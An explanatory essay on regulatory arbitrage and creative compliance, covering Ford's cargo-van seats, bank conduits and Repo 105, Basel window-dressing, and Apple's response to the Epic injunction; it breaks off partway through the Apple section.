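# Regulatory arbitrage and enforcement: how penalties, standards and supervision respond to firms that obey the letter of a rule, with lessons for AI governance

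## What is regulatory arbitrage, and why do written rules invite it?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that the law treats it more lightly than its economic substance warrants. Most writing about it concerns banks and taxpayers, but it occurs wherever the law puts different burdens on things that are alike for practical purposes, such as vehicles at a port, music services, workers or personal data.

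From 2009 Ford shipped Transit Connect vans to the United States from a factory in Turkey. The American duty was 25% on a vehicle for carrying goods and 2.5% on one "principally designed for the transport of persons". Ford's customers had ordered two-seat cargo vans, but Ford built each van with a second row of seats, declared it as a passenger vehicle, paid the 2.5%, and had a contractor remove the extra seats before the van left the port. Removing a seat took less than a minute, according to the record in the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019).

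Judges disagreed about whether this was allowed. In the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017), the trial judge sided with Ford and treated what later happened to the seats as irrelevant. The appeals judges reversed that ruling two years later because they read "principally designed" as requiring them to consider what the van was for. In March 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the penalty claims that followed, with no finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*.

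### Four terms that people run together

Scholars disagree about what counts as regulatory arbitrage. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation and complains that some writers now use it for every kind of legal avoidance since antiquity. Most of the literature relies on two definitions. In 1997 the law professor Frank Partnoy defined regulatory arbitrage as financial transactions "designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profit opportunities" created by differences between laws. Victor Fleischer, writing on corporate deals in 2010, widened this to any manipulation of a deal's structure that exploits "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". His example, repeated in Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019), is a company that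 would run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although its business is the same in either place.

The term *creative compliance* comes from the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet and means meeting the letter of a rule through an arrangement that defeats its purpose. *Whiter Than White Collar Crime* (McBarnet, 1991) draws on interviews with 105 accountants, solicitors and others to study how people avoid tax while escaping both legal control and the stigma of wrongdoing. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (McBarnet, 2006) applied the idea to company accounts, where a firm could take a practice that might be criminal in one legal form, repackage it in another, and claim that it was lawful. Creative compliance mostly overlaps with regulatory arbitrage, but the two differ when lawmakers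 are content to let people choose between two treatments, because a firm can then exploit the gap without defeating the purpose of the rules.

The legal theorist Leo Katz used the word *avoision* in 1996 for conduct that is not clearly either lawful avoidance or unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to AI law. Ford's seats were a fairly clear example of avoision, because one court approved of them and the next did not.

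*Evasion* is different from all three: it means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. The Ford settlement happens to contain an allegation of each sort. Ford could argue in open court that a van with a back seat is a passenger vehicle. The government also alleged that Ford had understated the value of some vans on its customs declarations, and for a figure that an importer knows to be false no reading of the tariff schedule is any help. (Ford denied liability for the lot.)

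### How a rule comes to measure the wrong thing

Lawmakers write rules to achieve some outcome. When Europe raised its duty on American chicken in the 1960s, the United States retaliated with a 25% duty on European trucks, still known as the chicken tax, to hurt foreign truck makers. But a customs officer cannot observe that aim or how a vehicle will be used. The officer sees a van on a dock and has to classify it the same way a colleague at the next port would.

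The lawmaker therefore writes the rule on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the thing that matters. The explanatory notes to the tariff list several: permanent seats with belts or anchor points, windows along the rear side panels, no fixed barrier behind the driver, carpet and interior lighting. These are sensible proxies. A parcel van has no use for a back seat, so a back seat is normally good evidence that a vehicle carries passengers. But that evidence becomes unreliable when someone has a reason to fake it, as importers do when the duty is ten times higher on vans without back seats.

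The firm then looks for the cheapest conduct that still passes. Ford's early vans had rear seats much like those in its passenger version. During the 2010 model year, Ford introduced a "cost-reduced" seat without head restraints or the mechanism for folding it forward. A second version had four of its seven seatback wires removed, a cheaper cover, and no black paint on the visible metal. Ford's engineers concluded that the seat still met federal safety standards after the change of fabric and the removal of the wires. They did no consumer testing of the seat, which no consumer was going to use. Before customers had ordered the vans in dispute, Ford had a contract with its port processor to discard all the seats. The seat nonetheless met the proxy. The trial judge, quoted by the Federal Circuit, called it "still a seat, albeit a cheaper and, perhaps, less attractive one".

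The law professor Jordan Barry has argued that regulatory arbitrage disappears if lawmakers write rules that accurately follow economic substance. This is true almost by definition, since arbitrage depends on a gap between the two. Fleischer replies, in effect, that the gap is permanent, because the legal system has an "intrinsically limited ability to attach formal labels" that follow the economics closely enough. The Ford case supports Fleischer. Officials could have followed the substance more closely by asking about order books, marketing and contracts with port processors. The appeals judges did so, but only after years of litigation about a single shipment. Following the substance this closely takes time and evidence, and it makes the outcome harder for an honest importer to predict.

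Lawyers call a command a *rule* when its content is fixed in advance, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A *purpose-based standard* is a command stated as an aim or quality, like a duty to drive safely, and officials or judges decide case by case what it requires. Provisions often mix the two. For example, "principally designed for the transport of persons" describes a quality, while the list of seats and windows in the notes is close to a rule.

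### When it pays

Firms restructure to get lighter legal treatment when the regulatory savings outweigh the increase in transaction costs. Fleischer describes such planning as rational under that condition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a van has a customs value of $20,000. The duty is $5,000 at 25% and $500 at 2.5%, so the saving is $4,500 a van. Suppose that fitting a dummy seat and taking it out again costs $300, and that redesign and legal advice cost $3 million once. For N vans,

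S = 4,500 × N, and T = 3,000,000 + 300 × N.

The scheme breaks even at about 714 vans. Looking one year ahead, an importer of 500 vans a year would therefore pay the full duty, while an importer of 50,000 would use the scheme and save a net $207 million. Fixed costs of this kind are one reason why it is mostly large firms that engage in arbitrage.

At 50,000 vans T comes to $360 each, or 1.8% of the van's value, so the scheme stays profitable until the two duty rates are within 1.8 percentage points of each other. Closing the gap halfway would achieve nothing. And once the van passes the test, the only thing left to improve is T: a seat that costs $100 less is worth another $5 million to the importer and nothing to anyone else. (The risk of a penalty, weighted by its probability, also belongs on T's side of the inequality.)

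In ordinary finance, if the same share trades at two prices, traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, explains why arbitrage does not close a price gap that comes from law. Suppose a bank owns a $100 share and has to hold extra capital against it, at a cost of 1% of the share's value. The position costs $101 in total. A derivative contract that gives the bank the same gains and losses, but carries a capital charge of 0.5%, costs $100.50. Trading cannot close that 50-cent gap, which lasts until somebody changes the capital rule.

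### The forms it takes

The most thorough way to avoid a rule is to leave its scope altogether. Napster, an early music-sharing service, controlled its network centrally, which exposed it to the litigation that eventually shut it down. The designers of a rival, Gnutella, tried to avoid the same legal trouble by building a network with virtually no intermediary. People could still copy songs, but copyright owners had no central operator to sue.

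Other firms stay within a rule's scope but use an exemption that lawmakers wrote for someone else. American copyright law once exempted "coin-operated machines" from the fee for public performance, a provision written for penny arcades. In the 1920s, jukebox makers put a coin slot on a music player and used the exemption.

Ford changed category, and other companies have done the same. The internet radio company Pandora bought a terrestrial radio station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties. Uber and other platform companies classified their drivers as independent contractors through their contracts, which avoided the costs of having employees.

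When a rule applies only above a certain size, a firm can avoid it by staying just below the threshold. Columbia Business School describes research on companies that do this by holding down their public float, the value of their shares held by outside investors. Michael Ewens, one of the researchers, doubts that companies can keep this up, because holding down the float takes effort and companies aim to grow. Staying below a threshold may therefore be more temporary than the other forms of regulatory arbitrage, at least when the threshold is based on something the firm wants to increase.

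A firm can also change the measured figure without changing the underlying activity. Benjamin Munyan, whose work Partnoy cites, found that subsidiaries of foreign banks use repurchase agreements (short-term loans structured as a sale and a buy-back) to make their balance sheets smaller on each quarterly reporting date than in the weeks between.

Finally, firms can change jurisdiction. Shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. After litigation in the Netherlands, the founders of Kazaa, another music-sharing service, sold the software to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law.

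Legal scholars divide regulatory arbitrage into broader types. Annelise Riles separates arbitrage between jurisdictions from arbitrage between categories. Kristelia García separates manipulating a statutory definition from using a law for purposes its drafters never intended, such as sending a baseless copyright notice to force a bad review off the internet. The more detailed list is more useful to people drafting laws because each form of arbitrage on it relates to a different clause.

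### Why it is not everywhere

Laws differ in many ways that firms could exploit, yet most firms pay most of their taxes and follow most rules in the way lawmakers expected. Fleischer lists five constraints on arbitrage. *Legal* constraints are anti-avoidance provisions, including clauses that let an authority disregard an arrangement with no economic substance. *Transaction costs* are T in the broad sense: finding a counterparty, bargaining, monitoring, and accepting a worse structure than the business would otherwise choose, as with the company that gives up Delaware for Bermuda. *Professional* constraints come from the risk to the reputations of lawyers and their firms, and *ethical* constraints come from lawyers' moral scruples about aggressive schemes. *Political* constraints affect companies that need the government's goodwill, for example to get a merger approved.

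These differ greatly in strength. Fleischer concedes that the professional and ethical constraints may be almost trivial in practice, because the conduct is so common. There is better evidence for the role of financial incentives. A study of American banks by Nicole Boyson, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, which Partnoy discusses, found more arbitrage among banks that capital requirements actually constrained, as S > T implies, because a bank that would hold the capital anyway has no S to gain. The study also found more arbitrage where managers' interests were closer to those of shareholders, which does not suggest that scruples restrain managers much.

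Pollman adds three constraints from the technology industry. One is *social licence*, the public's willingness to let a business operate. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, citing failures that bore on public safety and Uber's use elsewhere of Greyball, a software tool that showed officials a fake version of its app. Uber got a shorter licence the next year, with conditions. In New York the city council capped the number of ride-share vehicles, and a new minimum wage for drivers raised their pay by about 23% on average, which reduced what companies saved by not employing them. This constraint works only if people notice the conduct, so a repurchase agreement is unlikely to provoke a boycott. Pollman expects it to work best for consumer-facing companies whose conduct harms their own customers.

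Another is *bundling*. A firm cannot usually pick one law from a country and leave the rest. Facebook had run those 1.5 billion accounts from Ireland to benefit from low corporate tax, but it retreated from that arrangement and moved them to America once being in Ireland also meant following European privacy law. Location also affects access to talent and investors, which is why so many technology companies are based in California despite the expense.

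The last limit on arbitrage is that a firm may do better by changing the law than by getting around it. Uber could arbitrage the definition of an employee, but taxi laws were hostile to its business nearly everywhere, and operating only in the few friendly cities would have ruined its plan to grow, so it set out to get those laws rewritten. Pollman and Barry call this *regulatory entrepreneurship*, and it is little help to regulators even though it limits arbitrage.

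### The case for the defence

There is a respectable argument that Ford did nothing wrong. American customs law has long held that officials classify goods as they arrive and that importers may design goods to get the lowest duty, a practice known as tariff engineering. The customs lawyer John Peterson pointed out in Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) that other companies have avoided the same truck duty by importing the cab and chassis separately from the cargo body and joining them in the United States. People have to be able to act on a law's words and know what they will owe, and the written law can't protect them from officials who may disregard those words whenever they dislike the result.

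A second argument is that avoidance exposes bad rules. Firms do not spend money avoiding a rule that costs them little, so, as Partnoy notes, their efforts signal that the rule is expensive. Exchange-traded funds grew partly as a way around costly requirements on mutual funds, and many investors are glad to have them. Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein, quoted in Beylin (2020), argue that if people can choose which law applies to them, inefficient legal systems end up governing fewer and fewer transactions. The chicken tax supports this argument, since there seems little reason to protect a duty on vans that exists because of a 1960s trade dispute over poultry.

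But the signal shows only that S exceeds T for the firm, and its defenders also need to know how the rule affects everyone else. Suppose a rule costs a factory $1 million and spares its neighbours $5 million of harm, and the factory can escape the rule for $100,000. It will do so and gain $900,000, and it would do the same if the rule protected nobody. The argument from choice of law has the same flaw, because it works only when those who leave a regime also bear the consequences of leaving. Kazaa's sale to a company in Vanuatu is not evidence of whether copyright is efficient, because the musicians had no say in it.

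Those consequences harm third parties. According to figures Pollman cites, avoiding sales tax gave Amazon a price advantage of 8 to 10% over local shops during its first fifteen years. In an abstract on TaxProf Blog (2010), Fleischer writes that arbitrage shifts regulatory costs onto others, makes conduct less transparent and undermines the rule of law. Murray adds that it weakens a society's capacity to manage risks collectively. T is also waste. Ford paid to make at least tens of thousands of seats, ship them from Turkey and scrap them without using them to carry passengers.

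The argument from reliance on the words is the stronger of the two, and the reply to it has to be narrower. Advisers themselves do not always rely on the words. *Tax Advisors and Conflicted Citizens* observes that an adviser acting as the client's advocate may argue from the letter of the law or from its purpose, and may turn to purpose when the letter forbids what the client is doing. Partnoy would have us stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and ask whether the people involved reasonably believed that the transaction deserved the lighter treatment. Ford is a hard case under that test because it knew that no passenger would use the seats, but it also had a legal theory that persuaded a federal judge.

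An importer unsure how customs will classify a product can also request an advance ruling. The settlement obliges Ford to do so for certain new vehicles over five years, a requirement that Peterson called a "first". A firm with such a ruling knows what duty it will owe before it ships the goods, and customs has already reviewed features such as the seat.

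## What happened when banks optimised against capital and accounting rules?

Banks have practised regulatory arbitrage on a far larger scale than van importers, mostly against rules about capital. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Depositors and other creditors supply the rest of what it lends. If a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of debts and $8 of capital, it can lose $8 on its loans before it owes more than it owns. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because debt is cheaper and they bear only part of the damage when a bank fails. Other banks, depositors and taxpayers bear the rest, so regulators set a minimum level of capital.

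The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first international minimum in 1988:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

An ordinary corporate loan had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed $80 million of capital for $1 billion of such loans. Promises to lend had weights too, but the weight was zero for credit lines of under a year. If a bank moved its $1 billion of loans into a separate company and gave that company a 364-day credit line to fall back on, the bank could face much the same losses as before with little or no capital against them.

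### A trillion dollars in conduits

Banks did this through companies known as conduits, whose only business was holding assets. A conduit bought mortgages, company receivables and securities that would run for three to five years. It paid for them by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, IOUs that usually fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which could legally buy only highly rated paper. To get that rating, the bank behind the conduit (its sponsor) promised to repay the funds if the conduit could not.

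By July 2007 there was $1.3 trillion of this paper in the American market, twice as much as in January 2004 and more than the $940 billion of Treasury bills. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, collected the rating agency Moody's reports on all 938 conduits that it rated between 2001 and 2009. They matched conduits to sponsors and added records of about 778,000 individual sales of paper. The sponsors' promises came in four forms:

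| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to repay investors | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the conduit's assets were already in default | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion | 7.4% |
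| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also had longer-term debt with no guarantee | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Regulators required full capital for a credit guarantee, because it left the bank with the risk of bad loans. They required none for a liquidity guarantee, on the theory that it covered only a temporary shortage of cash. In practice, a liquidity guarantee left the bank with the same risk. It stopped applying only once the assets were in default, and the banks wrote the definition of default. For rated assets it usually meant a downgrade below investment grade, and for unrated ones a rise in late payments past a set level. Both happen slowly, while half the paper outstanding had a maturity of 28 days or less. A fund that saw trouble coming could therefore decline to renew and collect in full from the bank before the assets counted as in default.

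A 2003 Moody's guide openly explained that a bank could finance its customers this way "without using the sponsor's balance sheet or holding incremental regulatory capital".

The few banks that disclosed their conduit income earned about $1 million a year per $1 billion. Full capital for a $1 billion conduit would have been $80 million, which costs a bank an extra $4 million a year if shareholders want a return 5 percentage points above the cost of debt. On those figures, a conduit with full capital behind it would have lost $3 million a year, so the business existed because of the exemption.

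### The accounting rule that nearly stopped it

Regulators had a chance to close the gap after Enron collapsed in 2001 and investors learned that it had hidden debts in similar vehicles. In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, told companies to bring such vehicles onto their balance sheets. Its chairman reasoned that an operation belonged on a firm's books if the firm had the "risk and reward related to the operation". Moody's had already asked in a headline whether this was the end of asset-backed commercial paper.

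In July 2004 four American bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, even if their accounts included them. Banks now had to hold a tenth of the normal capital against a liquidity guarantee, or $8 million for a $1 billion guarantee.

American banks also faced a cruder test, the ratio of capital to total assets, which did count any conduit on the balance sheet. A gap in the new accounting rule let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's *expected loss* to someone else. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default happens, and on highly rated assets it was tiny. Banks sold notes that carried this loss and amounted to about 0.1% of a conduit's assets, or $1 million on $1 billion. The bank still bore any rare, very large loss. Citigroup restructured conduits with $93 billion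 of paper in this way and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

This is the clearest case of activity shifting when a rule changed, and it shifted only to a nearby provision of the same rules. Growth in asset-backed commercial paper stalled in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and resumed after the 2004 exemption. The amount that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years.

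### Who paid

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Money market funds stopped renewing the paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. Paper with the two weaker guarantees fell by about half relative to paper with liquidity guarantees. Paper with credit guarantees held up as well as paper with liquidity guarantees, evidently because investors understood that these two promises were worth the same.

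No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008, and holders of 97.5% of all conduits' commercial paper were repaid in full. Few sponsors published their losses on the assets, so Acharya and colleagues estimated them under two assumptions. If the assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion and outside investors lost $1.7 billion. If the assets lost 15%, the figures were $204 billion and $5.2 billion. The totals are guesses, but the sponsors' much larger share follows from the default record.

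For most large banks this was painful but survivable. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper, so a loss of about a tenth on the assets would have wiped out its capital. On 17 August 2007 it became the first bank to need a bailout, because it could not honour its guarantees.

Falling mortgage values caused the losses, and the conduits determined who bore them. A full 8% capital charge would have required the 30 largest sponsors to hold about $69 billion more capital, which matches the low estimate of losses but falls far short of the high one. The stronger argument for a full charge is that it would have made conduits unprofitable, so banks would probably not have set them up. Other investors would presumably have bought some of the same mortgages, and they might or might not have borne the losses with less borrowed money.

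### Was arbitrage the motive?

Acharya and colleagues tested this on 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets, from 2000 to 2006. If capital rules drove the business, banks short of capital should have done more of it. But the obvious measure, the regulatory capital ratio, showed only a weak relation that could have been due to chance. They reply that this is to be expected, since a bank that has successfully arbitraged the ratio will look well capitalised. That is reasonable, but it means the theory would fit either result, so the case for it has to rest on other evidence.

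They therefore tried plain equity divided by total assets, which banks had less reason to manage. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper was lower by 10.4% of its equity, or about 40% of the average holding. They found no such relation for paper with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. This difference is hard to explain if banks merely wanted the investments.

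Differences between countries also suggest that capital rules influenced banks' use of conduits. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital against conduit assets as against loans on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits, though two countries are a small sample. The timing after 2004 is also suggestive, although a housing boom was under way. Mortgage originators and structured-finance firms did not turn to liquidity guarantees during the same boom.

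Other economists have proposed motives unrelated to capital rules. A bank knows more than a money market fund about loans that it or its customers made, and a guarantee gives it a reason to choose them carefully. Banks may also be well placed to sell such guarantees, because savers move money into bank deposits when markets are under stress. Acharya and colleagues accept that guarantees improve incentives, but point out that this explains why a bank would keep some of the risk, not why it would keep nearly all of it. Others have blamed weak corporate governance and the distortions that government support creates. Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for the conduits in an earlier discussion paper but "an important motive" in the journal version, and the evidence supports the later wording better.

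After the crisis the FASB tightened its consolidation rules again, and American regulators withdrew the 2004 exclusion. The Basel Committee raised the weight on short credit lines to conduits from the 20% set in its second accord to 50%. It is harder to establish whether the lending then moved elsewhere. Funds outside the banking system now lend heavily to companies, a business known as private credit. The Basel Committee (2026) judged that banks' direct exposure to private credit was contained in aggregate, and that the indirect links needed watching. This would be consistent with capital rules having pushed risk out of the banks, but also with several other explanations.

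Regulators could easily find the conduits because they had written the exemption themselves, but they had no reliable account of who would bear the losses until the crisis.

### Repo 105

From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to lower their *net leverage*, which is roughly a bank's assets divided by its shareholders' money. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, was trying to do this. It could have sold assets, but many of its property holdings and loans would have sold for well below the values in its accounts. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), from an inquiry for the bankruptcy court, describes what Lehman did at the end of each quarter.

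Investment banks borrow heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over bonds for cash and buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. Accountants normally book a repo as a loan, so the bonds stay on the balance sheet and the debt appears there too.

Under the accounting standard of the time, SFAS 140, a repo could count as a sale if the bank gave up control of the bonds. A bank kept control if it held enough cash to buy replacements should the other side fail to return them. The standard gave cash worth 98% of the bonds as a typical case in which the bank kept control. Lehman received $100 of cash for every $105 of bonds, or about 95%, and concluded that it could not afford replacements and had therefore sold the bonds. It took them off its balance sheet, recorded a $5 derivative for its right to buy them back cheaply, and used the $100 to pay other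 debts. Seven to ten days later it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

The counterparty usually hadn't asked for the extra $5 of bonds. The bank included them to pass the test, just as Ford had put back seats in its vans.

Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a true sale, which it could not get under American law. The London firm Linklaters gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's European subsidiary. The opinion did not mention American accounting rules. Lehman's American units then sent their bonds to London so that the subsidiary could do the deals.

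| Quarter ending | Repo 105 in use | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

According to the working papers of Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually material when deciding whether to reopen a closed balance sheet. Repo 105 changed net leverage by 17 to 19 times that amount.

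The evidence of motive in Lehman's case is direct, not inferred from regressions. Lehman used Repo 105 even though it cost more than an ordinary repo, which the bank could have done with the same bonds and mostly the same counterparties. Ten days before a quarter closed, one employee reported that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". In April 2008 Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". Managers set internal limits, including one that capped quarter-end use at 120% of the average, but Lehman broke them. A former financial controller said that such limits were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. Valukas could see no reason for them except to keep the transactions "under the radar".

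Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met SFAS 140, so that question remains open. He concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against several executives and against Ernst & Young whether or not the accounting was technically correct, because Lehman's published accounts stated that it treated repos as borrowings and omitted both the Repo 105 sales and the obligation to buy the bonds back. Lehman could at least have defended the 5% margin in public, as Ford did with its seats, but telling investors that all repos were loans was much closer to evasion.

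Repo 105 did harm by concealing Lehman's leverage. Investors believed it was 12.1 when it was 13.9, and rating agencies, government regulators and Lehman's own directors did not know either. Repo 105 did not cause Lehman's collapse. The transactions mostly used bonds that were easy to sell, because the bank had failed to find counterparties for its less liquid holdings, and the property losses would have come regardless.

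In 2011 the FASB removed the collateral test, so a bigger margin no longer lets a bank book a loan as a sale. Other large firms may already have stopped doing this by then. Lehman's staff believed in late 2007 that theirs was the last one still doing it, although Valukas did not check this. But a bank can shrink its balance sheet on a reporting date without any special accounting. The foreign banks in Benjamin Munyan's quarter-end study did so with ordinary repos.

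Martin Kelly, a former financial controller, told Valukas that even a careful reader of Lehman's filings would not have found the practice. Uncovering it took the largest bankruptcy in American history and an inquiry whose nine-volume report appeared 18 months after the bank failed.

### Shrinking for the year-end

Since 2013 the Basel Committee has published a method for scoring banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The score combines a bank's shares of the totals for a sample of large banks on 13 indicators, such as size, cross-border lending and derivatives. A bank that scores at least 130 basis points, or 1.3%, is a *global systemically important bank* (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital, and the highest scorers must hold the most. Banks have reported most of the indicators as they stood on the last day of the financial year.

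The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) reported evidence that banks were temporarily cutting some of these figures at the year-end, known as *window-dressing*. Because scores are relative, this also hurts banks that don't do it by raising their scores. In an invented example, the banks in a sample hold $100 trillion of derivatives in total. For most of the year, one bank holds $3 trillion and another holds $2 trillion. In late December the larger one closes $1 trillion of contracts for ten days. The total falls to $99 trillion, and each of the two banks now has a share of 2.02%, so the larger bank looks no riskier than the smaller one.

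The size of the effect is disputed. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the committee's research attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window-dressing by G-SIBs, with derivatives prominent among the adjustments. That leaves about half with some other explanation. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, industry bodies that represent banks and derivatives dealers, replied that they did not believe the proposal rested on "robust evidence of such behaviour". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a dip in December proves little by itself. An analyst in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* noted that non-financial companies, which have no G-SIB score to lower, may dress their accounts too.

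No one has tied a bank failure to this practice, whereas failures have been tied to conduits. The Basel Committee worries that the practice leaves banks with too little capital for the risk they pose, and that it has side effects on financial stability and monetary policy. Annual figures could not show a dip on the day of measurement, so the Committee's researchers had to rely on a separate data collection. Their findings came out more than ten years after the scoring method was introduced.

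The committee's preferred remedy was to replace the year-end figure with an average of daily values. In the example above, the larger bank's daily average would be $2.97 trillion, so ten days of shrinking would gain it almost nothing. To report $2 trillion it would have to hold $2 trillion all year, which means actually becoming smaller. (Measuring on a surprise date would have a similar effect, much as secrecy does in bank stress tests.)

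How often banks measure their size makes a large difference. If the reported figure were an average of four quarter-end values, the same bank could shrink for ten days each quarter and still report $2 trillion, although its true daily average would be $2.89 trillion. It would bear the cost of shrinking for 40 days a year instead of ten, for the same reward. Lehman's record suggests that some banks would accept that extra cost.

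Daily figures are burdensome for banks to produce, particularly for assets with no market price. The committee considered allowing less frequent averages for the hardest items or for less systemic banks, but warned that a partial exemption could push window-dressing towards whichever indicators had the looser treatment. Banks might also put some of the effort they now spend on window-dressing into running a smaller balance sheet all year. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, expected the change to calm the repo market at year-end but possibly to reduce how much business banks could take on. That reduction would be a drawback for banks' clients, but it is close to the score's original purpose if regulators wanted the largest banks to be smaller or better capitalised.

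The Basel Committee had proposed a trial year in 2026 and a full start in January 2027, but did not publish its final amendments on window-dressing until 16 October 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026). Its decisions have no legal force, so national authorities still have to write them into their own rules, though a few had acted earlier rather than wait for the committee.

On the same day, the committee opened a consultation on the whole scoring method. Banks outside the main sample have had to publish their indicators if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Raising the threshold to €350 billion would exempt 24 of these banks, or 60% of the group, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026). The group's figures do not affect any other bank's score, but they let outsiders see which banks are approaching the main sample.

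## What happened when technology firms complied with the letter of orders and laws?

A court order against a single company should be harder to get around than the industry-wide rules the banks faced, because the judge has studied that company's business and can write the order to fit it. Apple tried to get around such an order, and its attempt is unusually well documented because the judge later made it hand over the papers in which its managers had planned their response.

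### The order and Apple's reply

Apple required developers who sold digital goods inside iPhone apps to use its payment system, In-App Purchase, and normally kept 30% of the price. It also stopped them from telling customers, inside the app, that they could pay elsewhere. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued in 2020 and lost most of its case. But on 10 September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled that these "anti-steering" rules were unfair under California law. Her one-page injunction barred Apple from prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that sent customers to other ways of paying.

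The injunction did not mention commissions. Apple had never charged one on purchases made through such links, because it had never allowed the links.

An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order in December 2021 and upheld it on 24 April 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 January 2024, and Apple put new terms into effect the same day. Developers could now apply for permission to include a link, on conditions that the Ninth Circuit eventually reviewed one by one. Judge Milan Smith wrote its opinion, Smith (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, which took these views of them:

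| Apple's condition | Practical effect | Ninth Circuit, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% commission on purchases within seven days of following a link | Linking cost developers more than In-App Purchase | Breach, because the rate was prohibitive |
| "Plain" buttons only, with a background matching the page | The button was invisible | Breach of the order's letter |
| Five permitted wordings | Developers could not write their own messages | Breach of the order's letter |
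| No link on any page that sold through In-App Purchase | Customers did not see the link while choosing what to buy | Breach of the order's spirit |
| Full-screen warning at every click | Some customers turned back | Breach of the order's spirit |
| Links that could not identify the customer | Customers had to log in again | Breach of the order's spirit |
| Video and news partners who used links lost their 15% rate | Their commission on in-app sales doubled to 30% | Undecided, returned to the district court |

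The commission was the main deterrent to using links. On a $10 purchase, a developer keeps $7.00 through In-App Purchase. Through a link, if card processing costs 5%, the developer pays Apple $2.70 and the card processor $0.50, and keeps $6.80. The 5% is an invented figure, though Apple knew that the real cost was above 3%. Developers therefore had no financial reason to choose the link, even if every customer who clicked on it went on to buy.

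Some customers give up before completing a linked purchase, which Apple called "breakage". With no commission, the same developer would keep $9.50 on each linked sale and would come out ahead until about 26% of customers dropped out. Apple's warning screen and extra login could therefore deter developers even without the commission it also charged.

By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and 17 of the 34 had not been selling through In-App Purchase.

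### What Apple's documents contained

Gonzalez Rogers reconstructed the planning in a contempt order of 30 April 2025, reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). In May 2023 Apple's managers compared two proposals. Under the first, Apple would charge nothing on linked purchases but restrict how links looked and where they appeared. The managers expected this to cost Apple between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in revenue if 10% to 25% of customers switched. Under the second, Apple would charge 27% and drop most of the restrictions, which they expected to cost tens of millions.

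Notes from a June meeting describe two alternative proposals. Apple would either charge a commission and give developers better placement, or charge no commission and allow them only a plain link. Apple then combined the commission from the first proposal with the restrictions from the second.

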